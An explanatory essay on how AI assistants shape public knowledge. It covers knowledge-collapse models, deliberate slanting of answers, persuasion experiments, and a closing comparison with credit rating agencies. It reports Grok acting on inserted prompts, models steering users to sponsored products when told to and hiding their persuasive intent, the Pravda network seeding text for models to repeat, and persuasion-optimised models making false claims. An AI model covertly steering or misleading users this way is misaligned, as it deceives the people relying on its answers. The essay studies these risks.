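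An experiment at The Washington Post had a more encouraging result. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble*, randomly assigned 37,561 readers to ordinary search results or to the same results with an AI answer on top. Readers with AI answers opened 18% fewer articles per search but searched 29% more often, so they opened 6% more articles overall. They also came across a wider range of topics, mostly because of the answers themselves.

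The extra searches all took place on the Post's own website, so the newspaper kept the readers. Lee and colleagues warn that an outside service such as Google might keep the follow-up searches. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, Google users didn't search more. The harm to publishers may therefore depend on who runs the assistant as well as on whether people use one.

### Models of knowledge collapse

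Le (2026), in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, reports that Peterson (2024) argued that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge. The worry is mainly about rare knowledge. If an AI summary keeps the common points and drops the unusual ones, and people then write from the summary, the next summary has fewer unusual points to draw on. The argument assumes that people don't notice what is missing, or don't think it worth the effort to find. Otherwise, they would have a reason to look for it.

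Acemoglu and colleagues model how AI changes people's incentive to study. In their model, a good decision needs both general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds work, and knowledge of one's own circumstances. A person who studies gains both, and some of the general knowledge passes to the community. AI that gives good personal recommendations makes studying less worthwhile. People who then study less are choosing sensibly for themselves, but they ignore the loss to the shared general knowledge that other people and the AI depend on.

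If people cut their effort sharply in response, the community can settle into either of two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none. Above some level of AI accuracy, only the state with no general knowledge remains. People are best off at an intermediate level of accuracy, and the MIT Stone Center's summary suggests permanently capping it. Better ways of pooling what people learn, by contrast, always help.

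These conclusions depend on the model's assumptions. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) stresses that collapse occurs only if people reduce their effort a lot once AI meets their immediate needs. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model consists of identical people and never overlaps with the next. Real communities include older people who can teach what they know, which could slow or prevent a collapse. In an extension of the model where AI generates some new knowledge itself, knowledge is no longer lost entirely. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) adds the assumption that AI gets worse as fewer people can detect its errors unaided, but the limited evidence on lost skill doesn't yet establish how strong this effect is.

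In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compare one global system that combines everybody's information with several local systems, each trained on nearby or specialised data. They find that replacing the local systems with the global one makes learning worse on at least one aspect of the world, even if it improves others.

Model collapse is a related idea, in which AI models get worse from training on the output of earlier models. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions of it in the literature and argue that several of the best-known scenarios are easy to avoid. For example, developers can keep training on the original human text. This preserves old knowledge but doesn't supply new knowledge, such as a revised drug warning.

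Le tested the difference by training a small language model on facts about 2,000 fictional people, each linked to a city that could change. In one test, 40% of the cities changed between model generations and 30% of the training text was fresh. Models that restarted from the original weights each generation gave an outdated city for 8% of people, compared with 21% for models that built on the previous generation. With entirely fresh text, the figure was at most 3%. The model was tiny by current standards and had no retrieval, but the test shows how text copied from earlier models can preserve facts that are no longer true.

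### When checking is cheap

Le also models the people who supply the fresh text. Being right is worth 1 to them, minus c if they find out the fact for themselves. They can also ask the AI for free and be right with probability a. As long as a is higher than 1 − c, people switch to asking. Less new knowledge then enters the text that trains the next model, and accuracy falls until a equals 1 − c. If c is 0.3 for everyone, the AI ends up right 70% of the time, and people are no better off than before it existed. The result is less harsh if c differs between people. When Le let it vary between 0 and 0.6, the average benefit rose to 0.84, compared with 0.70 without the AI, and the gains went to the people with the highest c.

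Making answers easy to check improves the outcome even when finding out from scratch takes everyone the same effort, c. Suppose checking an answer takes an effort of 0.05, and people find out for themselves only when the answer is wrong. The AI's accuracy and the average benefit then both settle at about 0.93. When c is 0.3, checking is worthwhile as long as it takes less than 0.21, or 70% of the effort of finding out from scratch. Similarly, in Grossman and Stiglitz's formula, cheaper research makes the price more informative.

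Assistants can make checking easier. Instead of searching a health service's website for an hour, the woman can ask for the relevant page, open it and read two sentences. But the page has to come from someone who looked into the matter independently, not from an assistant's answer. Le's result also assumes that people who check write down what they find and that it reaches the next model. If the woman discovers that an answer about ibuprofen is wrong, she may simply take paracetamol and tell nobody. Her check then protects her, but the assistant can still give the next person the same wrong answer.

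## Who can slant an assistant's answers, and does it change beliefs?

The woman on warfarin could also get a bad answer because someone slanted it deliberately. An assistant's owner can do this at several stages. The owner chooses the text that the model is trained on, then trains it further to make some kinds of answer more likely. The owner also writes the system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation and that users normally don't see, and influences which documents the assistant retrieves. Advertisers and governments mostly have to work through the owner, but anyone can publish text online and hope that assistants will use it.

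### Owners' instructions and training

Rewriting a system prompt takes minutes and can affect every conversation from then on. The best-known cases involve Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's company xAI. In February 2025, users who looked at Grok's reasoning found an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI removed the instruction and said an employee had added it without permission. In May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*). xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt and began publishing Grok's prompts. In July, xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims, and Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler.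 xAI apologised and withdrew the instruction.

People noticed the May and July episodes because Grok's answers were crude and many were public replies to posts on the social network X. If an owner told an assistant to favor one company slightly in private conversations, outsiders might never find out. The known cases are therefore a poor guide to how common slanting is.

Slant that comes from training is harder to find, because there is no instruction to leak. Also in July 2025, people who read the reasoning of a new version of Grok saw it searching for Musk's posts before it answered questions about Israel and the Palestinians. Its published prompt didn't tell it to. One explanation is that the model had learned who owned it and treated his opinions as relevant. Columbia Journalism Review describes a later case from Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that Grok writes and edits. On 31 January 2026,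 a day after the release of a batch of files about Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, although the new batch mentioned him several times. This may have been an ordinary error, and nothing shows that anyone at xAI asked for it.

An answer can be slanted even if every statement in it is true. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) uses the term covert political bias for patterns such as adding caveats to one side's claims but not the other's. When the researchers gave a leading model identically structured prompts about left-wing and right-wing topics, the answers differed markedly in engagement, emphasis and tone. Someone who asks only one of the two questions sees a reasonable answer and has nothing to compare it with.

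### Advertisers

Google extended advertising to its AI search summaries on desktop computers in May 2025, and OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). OpenAI's advertisements reportedly reached about $100 million in annualised revenue within six weeks. When OpenAI announced the pilot, it said the advertisements would be labelled, appear below the answer and not influence it. Users can see the label, but they have to trust the company that the answer is unaffected.

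The difference between advertisements and unpaid suggestions was already causing confusion before the pilot. In December 2025, a paying ChatGPT user posted a screenshot of what looked like an advertisement for the exercise company Peloton in an unrelated conversation. Nobody could have told from the screenshot alone whether anyone had paid for it. OpenAI said it was an unpaid app suggestion, but turned such suggestions off.

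If an owner wanted to sell its assistant's answers, the model would probably comply. *Just Ask for a Table* describes a test of 23 leading models in which the operator's instructions gently favoured a sponsored flight. Most recommended it, although it cost about twice as much as the alternative. The paper's own finding is more encouraging, since a short request for a comparison table defeated the steering in 12 models. A table helps when the drawback is a price, because the price then appears next to a lower one. It would help the woman less if the model left a sponsored painkiller's bleeding risk out of the table.

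An owner that accepted such payments would have the same conflict of interest as a credit rating agency paid by the companies it rates. But the researchers wrote the instructions themselves, so their evidence shows how models respond to such instructions, not whether any owner has given them.

### Governments

China's rules for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require the services' output to uphold "core socialist values". When DeepSeek's assistant became popular worldwide in January 2025, users posted recordings of it starting to answer questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square killings of 1989 and then deleting what it had written, which made the censorship visible. DeepSeek had also released the model itself, and developers who ran it on their own computers, without the app's filter, found that it still avoided some subjects or repeated the government's position.

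Governments elsewhere have relied more on pressure. In July 2025, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order covers only government purchases, but a company that also sells to the public may find it easier to train one model for both. That month, Missouri's attorney general demanded documents from Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their assistants had ranked Trump badly on his record on antisemitism. In India in February 2024, a user posted an answer from Google's Gemini that some experts had called Prime Minister Narendra Modi's policies fascist. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and Google replied that it had moved quickly to address the problem.

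We know about the attorney general and the minister because they acted in public. A private request from an official to an owner would leave no such public trace. The Indian case is some evidence that pressure changes answers, but the American cases show only that officials tried to change them.

### Outsiders who write for the models

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Russian claims in dozens of languages. Viginum, a French government agency, exposed it in early 2024. The sites publish millions of articles a year but attract few human readers, so some researchers suspect that they are meant mainly for search engines and AI models. In a test NewsGuard reported in March 2025, ten leading assistants repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers.

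Maxim Alyukov, Mykola Makhortykh and colleagues disputed that picture later the same year. They asked four assistants about claims linked to the network and found that 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% cited one of the network's sites, often to cast doubt on it. Both results can be right, because NewsGuard's questions include leading ones and requests for help spreading a falsehood, which make a bad answer more likely. Alyukov and colleagues think assistants cite such sites mainly where reliable sources have published little, a situation researchers call a data void.

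Data voids also occur in medicine. There may be few good pages about taking warfarin with an obscure herbal supplement, so a dozen pages from the supplement's seller could make up most of what an assistant finds. A company that sold ibuprofen could hardly do the same, because thousands of trustworthy pages warn against taking it with warfarin.

Companies already try openly to influence assistants' answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) reports that they find this hard because the sources assistants cite most keep changing. One public relations executive described a single tactic that always works as a "mythical unicorn". These changes hinder manipulation, but they also alter the answers that other users get.

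### Slant that nobody planned

Klonick and DiResta (2026) argue in *Invisible Source Skew* that routine product decisions can change what assistants tell people, even if nobody wants to mislead them. Their first example is a drop in how often ChatGPT cites Reddit when it searches the web. According to the tracking firm Promptwatch, Reddit's share of those citations averaged 3.83% between 18 July and 7 August 2026, but only 0.52% from 14 to 17 August. OpenAI gave no explanation.

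Outsiders have tried to explain why ChatGPT began citing Reddit much less. On 8 August, the share of ChatGPT's background searches directed at particular websites rose from 0.37% to 16.8% in a day. But Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* points out that Reddit's share of citations only dipped that day and collapsed six days later. Promptwatch can't rule out a fault in its data collection, and Willison (2026), in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale*, notes that its figures cover only the prompts it tracks. He also tried to find out whether OpenAI had told ChatGPT to avoid Reddit, but couldn't because the company obscures its system prompts. According to Axios, Reddit's share also fell in Google's AI products over the same period, but by much less (11% in the summaries and 31% in AI Mode, Google's conversational search).

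An earlier drop shows how such a change could happen without anyone intending it. In September 2025, Reddit's share of ChatGPT's citations fell from about 10% to about 2%. Around the same time, Google stopped letting automated tools request 100 search results at once. Some analysts think the companies supplying search data to OpenAI then lost access to the lower results, where Reddit threads often appear. If so, a change Google made for its own reasons altered the sources behind ChatGPT's answers. The analytics firm Semrush doubted that this could explain the whole drop. Search Engine Land reported that ChatGPT began to favour Reddit that autumn, so outside observers disagree even about the direction of the change.

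Klonick and DiResta's second example is Grokipedia. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, noticed that suggested corrections had been waiting for more than six weeks, although Grok had once decided on them in about three minutes. They submitted an indisputable update, that SpaceX had gone public in June, and it joined the queue. They examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision from the previous three months. None of the roughly 480 pages with archived copies from before and after 24 April had changed, but the articles still looked as authoritative as before.

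Other assistants cite Grokipedia's articles. In a Guardian test of more than a dozen questions, GPT-5.2 cited Grokipedia nine times, according to Gizmodo's *LLM Brainrot Is Here*. The marketing firm Ahrefs counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across AI systems, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, compared with roughly 25 million for Wikipedia. Ahrefs published that count in March 2026, before the freeze, so it doesn't measure how much stale information reached users. But xAI didn't announce the freeze, and the makers of other assistants had no obvious reason to stop using the site.

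Grokipedia had problems besides its age. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* reports a Cornell Tech analysis which found that 6% of its citations, or 2.6 million, were to sources that Wikipedia's editors reject. The most alarming examples, such as 42 citations of a white nationalist forum, are a tiny part of that total. By October 2026 Grokipedia was accepting edits again, according to *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. A month later, Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, still found many errors in Grokipedia but thought it was good at finding details in obscure parts of the internet.

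Nobody has to intend the result, because each decision-maker sees only their own part of the system. An engineer who stops an editing program may be saving money or preparing a new version. Another company's retrieval software may pick a page because it is relevant, detailed and easy to read, and the page still has those qualities after its upkeep stops. The user sees an answer and perhaps a link. Hardwig allowed a layperson to distrust an expert who has a stake in the outcome or is covering for colleagues, but here she would find no such motive.

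Klonick and DiResta extend the argument to training data. In August 2026, Google won a bankruptcy auction for Spirit Airlines' internal records, including about 100 million emails, with a $10 million bid. The sale still needed approval, and nobody outside Google knows how it would use the records. But healthy companies don't sell their emails, so models could end up learning how businesses work mainly from businesses that failed.

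### How far a persuasive assistant moves opinions

A slanted answer does harm only if people believe it. The largest test of whether they do is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 models, including GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, instructed to argue for a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and participants moved about 9 points further towards the model's position than a control group did.

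Persuasion depended most on the number of factual claims. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence moved people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling it to be persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point. Further training for persuasion raised the effect of a small open-weight model from about 6 points to about 9, matching one of the much larger commercial models. So an owner can influence people without the best model or data on each user.

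The methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the conditions the researchers estimated to be most persuasive, the effect rose to 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the inaccuracy seems to have been a by-product, probably because a model that tries to produce as many facts as possible starts to run out of true ones. When the researchers told one model to invent its evidence, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive.

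*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with laypeople, professional canvassers and elite debaters, four of them world champions. The models beat the debaters by 4.6 points on the same kind of scale, and still won by about 4 after the debaters had practised against the AI. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' message length and speed, its advantage disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37.

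Most of the effect fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained after a month. In the 2026 study, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 five to ten months later, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A false belief can still do harm before it fades, as it could if the woman is wrong about ibuprofen on the day she takes it.

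People were also bad at noticing false claims. In the 2026 study, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with the listener's sense that the persuader had made things up. Listeners' feeling that they had learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Persuasion that users don't ask for

Researchers had arranged for all these participants to have a conversation about a political issue, whereas an owner who wanted to change opinions secretly would have to wait for a suitable moment. To test this, Velez and colleagues built an assistant that 3,160 Americans used for four weeks and then for eight more. During those eight weeks, it secretly argued with some of them about universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject could come up naturally, always against the person's existing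 view. Another group used an ordinary version and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 0.05 points on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from zero. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much. On a hypothetical ballot, the effect would be 1 percentage point for the hidden persuasion, which could easily be chance, and 21 points for the open conversation.

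Part of the reason is that the subject rarely came up. The assistant mentioned it in about 3.4% of the group's conversations, and 40% of people never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But rarity can't explain everything, because Velez and colleagues estimate that hidden persuasion moved even the people it reached by only 0.068 standard deviations. The hidden arguments were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 for the open arguments, and the weekly surveys showed no clear sign that the effect grew over time.

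People in the hidden-persuasion group were slightly more likely to notice that the assistant was trying to persuade them, rating it about 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale than the control group did. They trusted and used it as much as the control group, but were slightly less willing to continue with it or recommend it. Velez and colleagues conclude that an owner who pushed harder would risk losing customers. The experiment is good evidence against the fear that a few words in a system prompt could quietly swing an election. But the instructions were deliberately restrained, and participants knew they were in a study. The experiment also didn't test what happens when an owner trains a model to persuade or has it retrieve biased sources.

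Hidden promotion of products has a much larger effect. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular e-book readers to choose a book to keep, using either a search page or an assistant running on one of five leading models. The researchers had secretly labelled a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored one about 20% of the time. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored, and it counts as zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

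| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant that listed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant that argued for sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| The same, with instructions to hide its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

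Labels made no statistically significant difference to what people chose, which is a bad sign for rules that rely on disclosure. Hiding the intent made the assistant less effective, as one would expect from Velez and colleagues' results, but the assistant still nearly doubled the share who chose a sponsored book compared with the search page. Only 14.6% of people in that group reported noticing any bias. The group as a whole was as likely as the others to keep a sponsored book instead of taking a dollar, and most of those who kept it didn't change their minds when the researchers told them what had happened.

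The difference between the two experiments probably has more to do with who raises the subject than with how little a free book matters to most people. Someone looking for a book has asked for advice, often has no firm opinion, and acts on the answer at once, whereas someone discussing a holiday budget hasn't asked about universal basic income and already has a view on it. The woman with the headache is more like the reader choosing a book, though people might take more care over a medicine. So an owner who wanted to influence people would probably have more success slanting answers about products and health than bringing up politics, at least where the user has no other source of information.

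### When persuasion corrects people

The same abilities can make people's beliefs more accurate. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in 2024 that a conversation with GPT-4 Turbo reduced people's belief in a conspiracy theory of their own choosing by about 20% on average, and that the effect had not faded two months later. Velez and colleagues cite a review of nine trials in which such conversations reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations, somewhat more than the open conversation in their own study did. Unlike a leaflet, the model can respond to the particular evidence that a believer finds convincing.

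*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) found that talking with a chatbot reduced hostility between political camps, but the main effects were gone at a later follow-up. Participants had also agreed to talk to a chatbot that challenged their expectations, which committed partisans may not choose to do on their own.

These results are an argument for assistants, because few people have a patient, well-informed friend to discuss their doubts with. But they don't show that assistants tend to lead people to the truth, since other experiments have used AI to persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories. Listeners can hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so whether a conversation corrects or misleads them depends mostly on the people who build and instruct the model.

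### What concentration adds

Newspapers and pharmacists can also be biased, but when a society has many of them, their biases partly cancel out. Suppose twenty assistants have equal numbers of users, and each moves its users' support for a policy by one point, in a direction independent of the others. The typical shift in the whole population is then 1/√20, or about 0.22 points. If everyone uses a single assistant, the shift is a full point. That could decide a close vote, even though no individual user would notice the influence.

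With a single assistant, the shift also happens to everyone at the same time. Promptwatch's *ChatGPT Citation Drop After GPT-5.3* (2026) reports that the average number of sources per ChatGPT answer fell around the release of a new model on 4 March 2026, and that it fell for all of ChatGPT's models, so users who had stayed with an older one were affected too. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues warn that even if every side in a political campaign can use the best AI, the companies that own it can still decide which positions it will argue for.

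Outsiders could catch a slant like this because it has to appear in the answers. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors repeatedly give an assistant the same prompts and look for changes. Suppose an update raises the share of answers that recommend one painkiller from 50% to 55%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this by the usual statistical standard, an auditor needs about 1,600 answers from before the update and 1,600 from after. That is affordable, but somebody must have asked the right question before the update and saved the answers, because the old version may no longer be available.

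Each user of an assistant sees only their own answer, whereas a newspaper's readers and rivals all see the same story and can quote it as evidence of slant. The woman's answer depended on how she worded the question and perhaps on her earlier conversations. If her neighbour asked about the same two drugs and got different advice, neither could tell whether the difference came from a payment, a change of sources, the wording or chance.

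## Why did credit ratings fail the people who relied on them?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, investors around the world bought American mortgage securities that they couldn't assess for themselves, because a few trusted credit rating agencies had judged them safe. A credit rating is an opinion, written as a grade, on how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. On the Standard & Poor's (S&P) scale, AAA is the safest grade, and anything below BBB− is known as junk. Levin (2010), in *Opening Statement of Senator Carl Levin*, put the historical expected loss on AAA investments at less than 0.05%, or five cents on every $100.

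A pension fund that owns thousands of bonds can't investigate every borrower, so it relies on credit ratings, much as the woman on warfarin relied on the assistant's "no" instead of reading drug trials.

### Who paid for the ratings

John Moody started rating railroad bonds in 1909 and sold his ratings to investors. Around 1970, the main agencies began charging the issuer (the company or bank that sells the bond) instead. One reason for this arrangement, called issuer-pays, was that a rating is hard to keep secret. If one investor buys it and ten others hear about it, the agency has served eleven people for one fee. *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies* (Cole and Cooley, 2023) finds that charging investors works well if an agency can stop its ratings from spreading to people who haven't paid, but otherwise produces too few ratings. In 2009, the economist Lawrence White told the Senate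 Banking Committee that three smaller agencies still charged investors.

Levin compared the issuer-pays system to a party in a court case paying the judge's salary. The system was worse in one way, because an issuer could see the proposed rating before deciding whether to pay for its publication. An issuer that disliked the rating could go to another agency instead.

### When the rules require a rating

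US regulators began writing ratings into their rules in the 1930s. In 1936, the official who supervised national banks barred them from buying bonds that the rating agencies' manuals classed as speculative. The ban covered more than 1,000 of roughly 2,000 publicly traded bonds. In 1975, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) created a category of nationally recognised agencies, whose ratings helped to determine how much capital a broker had to hold. Other regulators adopted the category. It initially included seven firms, but mergers reduced them to three (S&P, Moody's and Fitch), and the SEC admitted no others until 2003.

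Partnoy (1999), in *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets*, argued that these rules changed what the agencies were selling. A good rating had become a "regulatory license" that allowed a pension fund to buy a bond, or a bank to hold less capital against it, even if the rating contained no new information about the borrower.

Partnoy illustrates this with an imaginary company that grades meat. Shoppers pay attention to its grades only while they are accurate, so the company has to be careful. Then the government rules that shops may sell only meat that an approved company has graded A. The company can now give an A to meat full of fat and filler, and shops will still pay for the grade. It still needs the government's approval, but it depends less on shoppers' trust.

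Partnoy's main evidence is that the agencies grew more important in the 1930s and again from the 1970s, when he thinks their ratings were becoming less informative. Many downgrades came only after the bad news was public. Even a Moody's executive complained in 1995 that regulators' use of ratings was a "chronic sickness" in the business. But the rules that relied on ratings had been in place for decades before the mortgage boom, so they alone can't explain why ratings failed so badly when they did. The rules weakened the penalty for an inaccurate rating, but agencies had a much stronger motive to issue one during the boom.

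### The subprime record

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to someone with a weak credit history. Banks pooled thousands of mortgages and sold the right to the borrowers' payments in slices called tranches. Payments went to the top tranche first, so it would lose money only after the lower ones had lost everything. A pool of risky loans could therefore produce securities with AAA ratings. Banks then bought lower tranches from many pools, combined them and sliced them again to make collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). Some of these new slices were also rated AAA.

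Moody's gave its top rating, AAA, to 9,029 mortgage-backed securities in 2006, according to the chairman of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry, quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody's Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010). Senator Carl Levin reported in April 2010 that 93% of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 had since fallen to junk, as had 91% of those issued in 2007. The commission's final report found that 83% of all the mortgage securities Moody's rated AAA in 2006, not only subprime ones, were later downgraded.

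The three agencies' combined annual revenue rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007. *Credit Ratings and Structured Finance* (Josephson and Shapiro, 2015) notes that Moody's tripled its profits between 2002 and 2006.

AAA mortgage securities lost far less than the downgrades suggest. The economists Juan Ospina and Harald Uhlig later calculated that their losses averaged 2.3% by 2013, though this was still more than 40 times the historical figure that Levin gave. Investors who had to sell during the panic did much worse, because the downgrades drove down prices. Levin thought the mass downgrades that began in July 2007 were the most likely immediate trigger of the crisis.

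### Conflict, unchecked reliance and shared assumptions

There is good evidence that the agencies' conflict of interest affected their ratings. One S&P analyst wrote that a new model was late because staff had to "massage the sub-prime and Alt-A numbers to preserve market share" (Alt-A loans are a grade safer than subprime). S&P also held back a revised CDO model for over a year, and its emails show that staff expected the model to force downgrades of existing securities. According to research described by Josephson and Shapiro, analysts' adjustments to their models' results for CDOs nearly always enlarged the AAA tranche, and the average adjustment grew from 6% to 18.2% between 2003 and 2007. In another study, top-rated securities from large issuers, the agencies' best customers, did worse than those from small issuers. Honest mistakes about the housing market wouldn't easily explain either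 pattern.

But the agencies also relied on information nobody had checked. Investors took the agencies' word, and the agencies took the banks' word about the loans because no rule required them to verify it. An earlier draft by Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009) cites one agency's review of 45 loan files, which found signs of fraud or misrepresentation in almost every file. In January 2007, an S&P analyst asked colleagues whether loans from the lender Fremont needed special care and was told they didn't. Three weeks earlier, S&P analysts had been passing around an article about Fremont's bad loans. Hardwig's chain of people taking each other's word is supposed to end with someone who has the evidence, but many of these chains ended with a false loan application.

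Finally, the agencies' models shared assumptions about house prices. Subprime lending had grown up after the last US housing downturn, so the available data came almost entirely from good years for housing, and the models gave little weight to a nationwide fall in prices. Suppose a CDO contains 100 lower tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its AAA investors lose money only if more than 20 fail. The chance of that is less than one in a million if the tranches fail independently, but 5% if they all depend on national house prices and fail together. An investor who compared S&P's rating with Moody's would have learned little about this risk, because both agencies had made the same mistake.

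These causes need different remedies. An agency that took no money from issuers would still have lacked data on a housing crash, and even a perfect model would not have prevented an agency from ignoring the results to keep a customer. It is hard to say how much each cause contributed, but the adjustments and the emails make it implausible that the agencies were merely unlucky.

### When inflating a rating pays

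In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) modelled a single agency that chooses between honest and inflated ratings. In the model, half of all investments are good and never default, and the other half are bad and default with probability p. The agency receives a private signal about whether an investment is good or bad, which is right with probability e, and then proposes a rating. The issuer pays to publish a good rating but refuses a bad one because it would put buyers off.

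A fraction α of investors are trusting and take ratings at face value. The rest are sophisticated, which means that they understand the agency's incentives, although they can't see its signal. If an investment with a good rating defaults, investors find out whether the agency lied. If it did, they ignore its ratings from then on, and it loses future profits worth ρ. An agency that gives a good rating after a bad signal is caught only if the investment really is bad and then defaults, so its expected penalty is epρ. It inflates its ratings if

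2αG − N > epρ.

The left side is the most an issuer would pay for an inflated rating. G is the price per unit that investors will pay for two units if they believe a good rating, and N is the price they will pay for one unit without a rating. Both prices are net of the return investors require.

Suppose an investment returns 100 if it doesn't default and nothing if it does. Bad investments default half the time, and the signal is right 90% of the time. An unrated investment then returns 75 on average, and one with an honest good rating returns 95. Investors require a return of 49 on their first unit and 76 on their second. Without a rating, they buy only one unit, for up to 75 − 49 = 26. If they believe a good rating, they buy two, at 95 − 76 = 19 each. The condition becomes

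38α − 26 > 0.45ρ.

If losing its reputation would cost the agency 10, inflating ratings is profitable when more than about 80% of investors are trusting. At a cost of 20, the threshold rises to about 92%. Above a cost of roughly 27, inflating is unprofitable even if every investor is trusting. The exact thresholds depend on the model's simplified pricing, which excludes sophisticated investors from sales at inflated ratings.

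More trust leads to more inflated ratings for a reason that doesn't depend on those details. Each additional trusting investor makes an inflated rating worth more to the issuer, so the agency can charge a higher fee without increasing its expected penalty. If nobody took ratings at face value, no issuer would pay for an inflated one. In the model, then, having issuers pay for ratings is harmful only when some investors trust them.

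A more accurate agency can also be more tempted to inflate. If the signal is right 95% of the time instead of 90%, the 80% threshold falls to about 72%. The agency is now more likely to be caught inflating, but investors will pay more for what it recommends. Bolton and colleagues find that either effect can be larger, so we can't assume a better model makes its owner more honest.

The model probably overstates the penalty for lying. Bolton and colleagues admit it is "somewhat extreme" to assume that investors can always tell afterwards whether the agency lied. After 2007, the agencies could say their own models had been wrong, which was partly true. The less certain investors are that an agency lied, the smaller its expected penalty and the more it gains from inflating ratings.

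### Spending a good reputation

The agencies' standard defence was that they would never risk their reputations for a fee. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) tested this argument in a model where reputation changes over time. In the model, the argument holds only if a large enough part of an agency's income comes from something other than rating complex products. When rating complex products becomes a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough, it always inflates its ratings of them.

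This can lead to a cycle in which an agency rates accurately until investors trust it, then uses that trust to sell inflated ratings. Mathis and colleagues support this by reporting that, other things being equal, the share of subprime securities rated AAA rose over the eight years before their paper. Shared optimism about house prices could also have caused the rise, so the rise is weaker evidence than the emails.

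Booms strengthen the temptation to inflate ratings. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro, in *Ratings Quality over the Business Cycle*, point out that the value of a reputation depends on conditions such as fees and default rates. When house prices are rising, few loans default, so few bad ratings are exposed, and agencies have a lot of new business to win.

This is a problem for anyone who judges a source by its track record, which Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence. A long run of accurate ratings showed that an agency had been careful when accuracy was profitable, but couldn't show what it would do once complex products brought in much more money. The woman's 60 correct answers have the same limitation if her assistant's owner later changes how it makes money.

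### What the reforms changed

In 2008, New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, got the three main agencies to agree to charge issuers upfront for rating mortgage securities, whatever the rating. In Bolton and colleagues' model, this removes the agency's reason to inflate ratings. But issuers can still hide ratings they dislike, so Bolton and colleagues would also require agencies to publish every rating an issuer requests. They warn that an agency with a guaranteed fee may put less effort into its analysis.

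The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 strengthened the SEC's oversight and told federal regulators to remove references to credit ratings from their rules, as Partnoy had recommended in 1999, but it did little to change who pays for ratings (Insurance Journal, 2011). A Senate panel suggested that the SEC rank agencies by the accuracy of their ratings. Congress asked the SEC to study a system in which an independent body would choose the agency for each deal, but the SEC never set up such a system.

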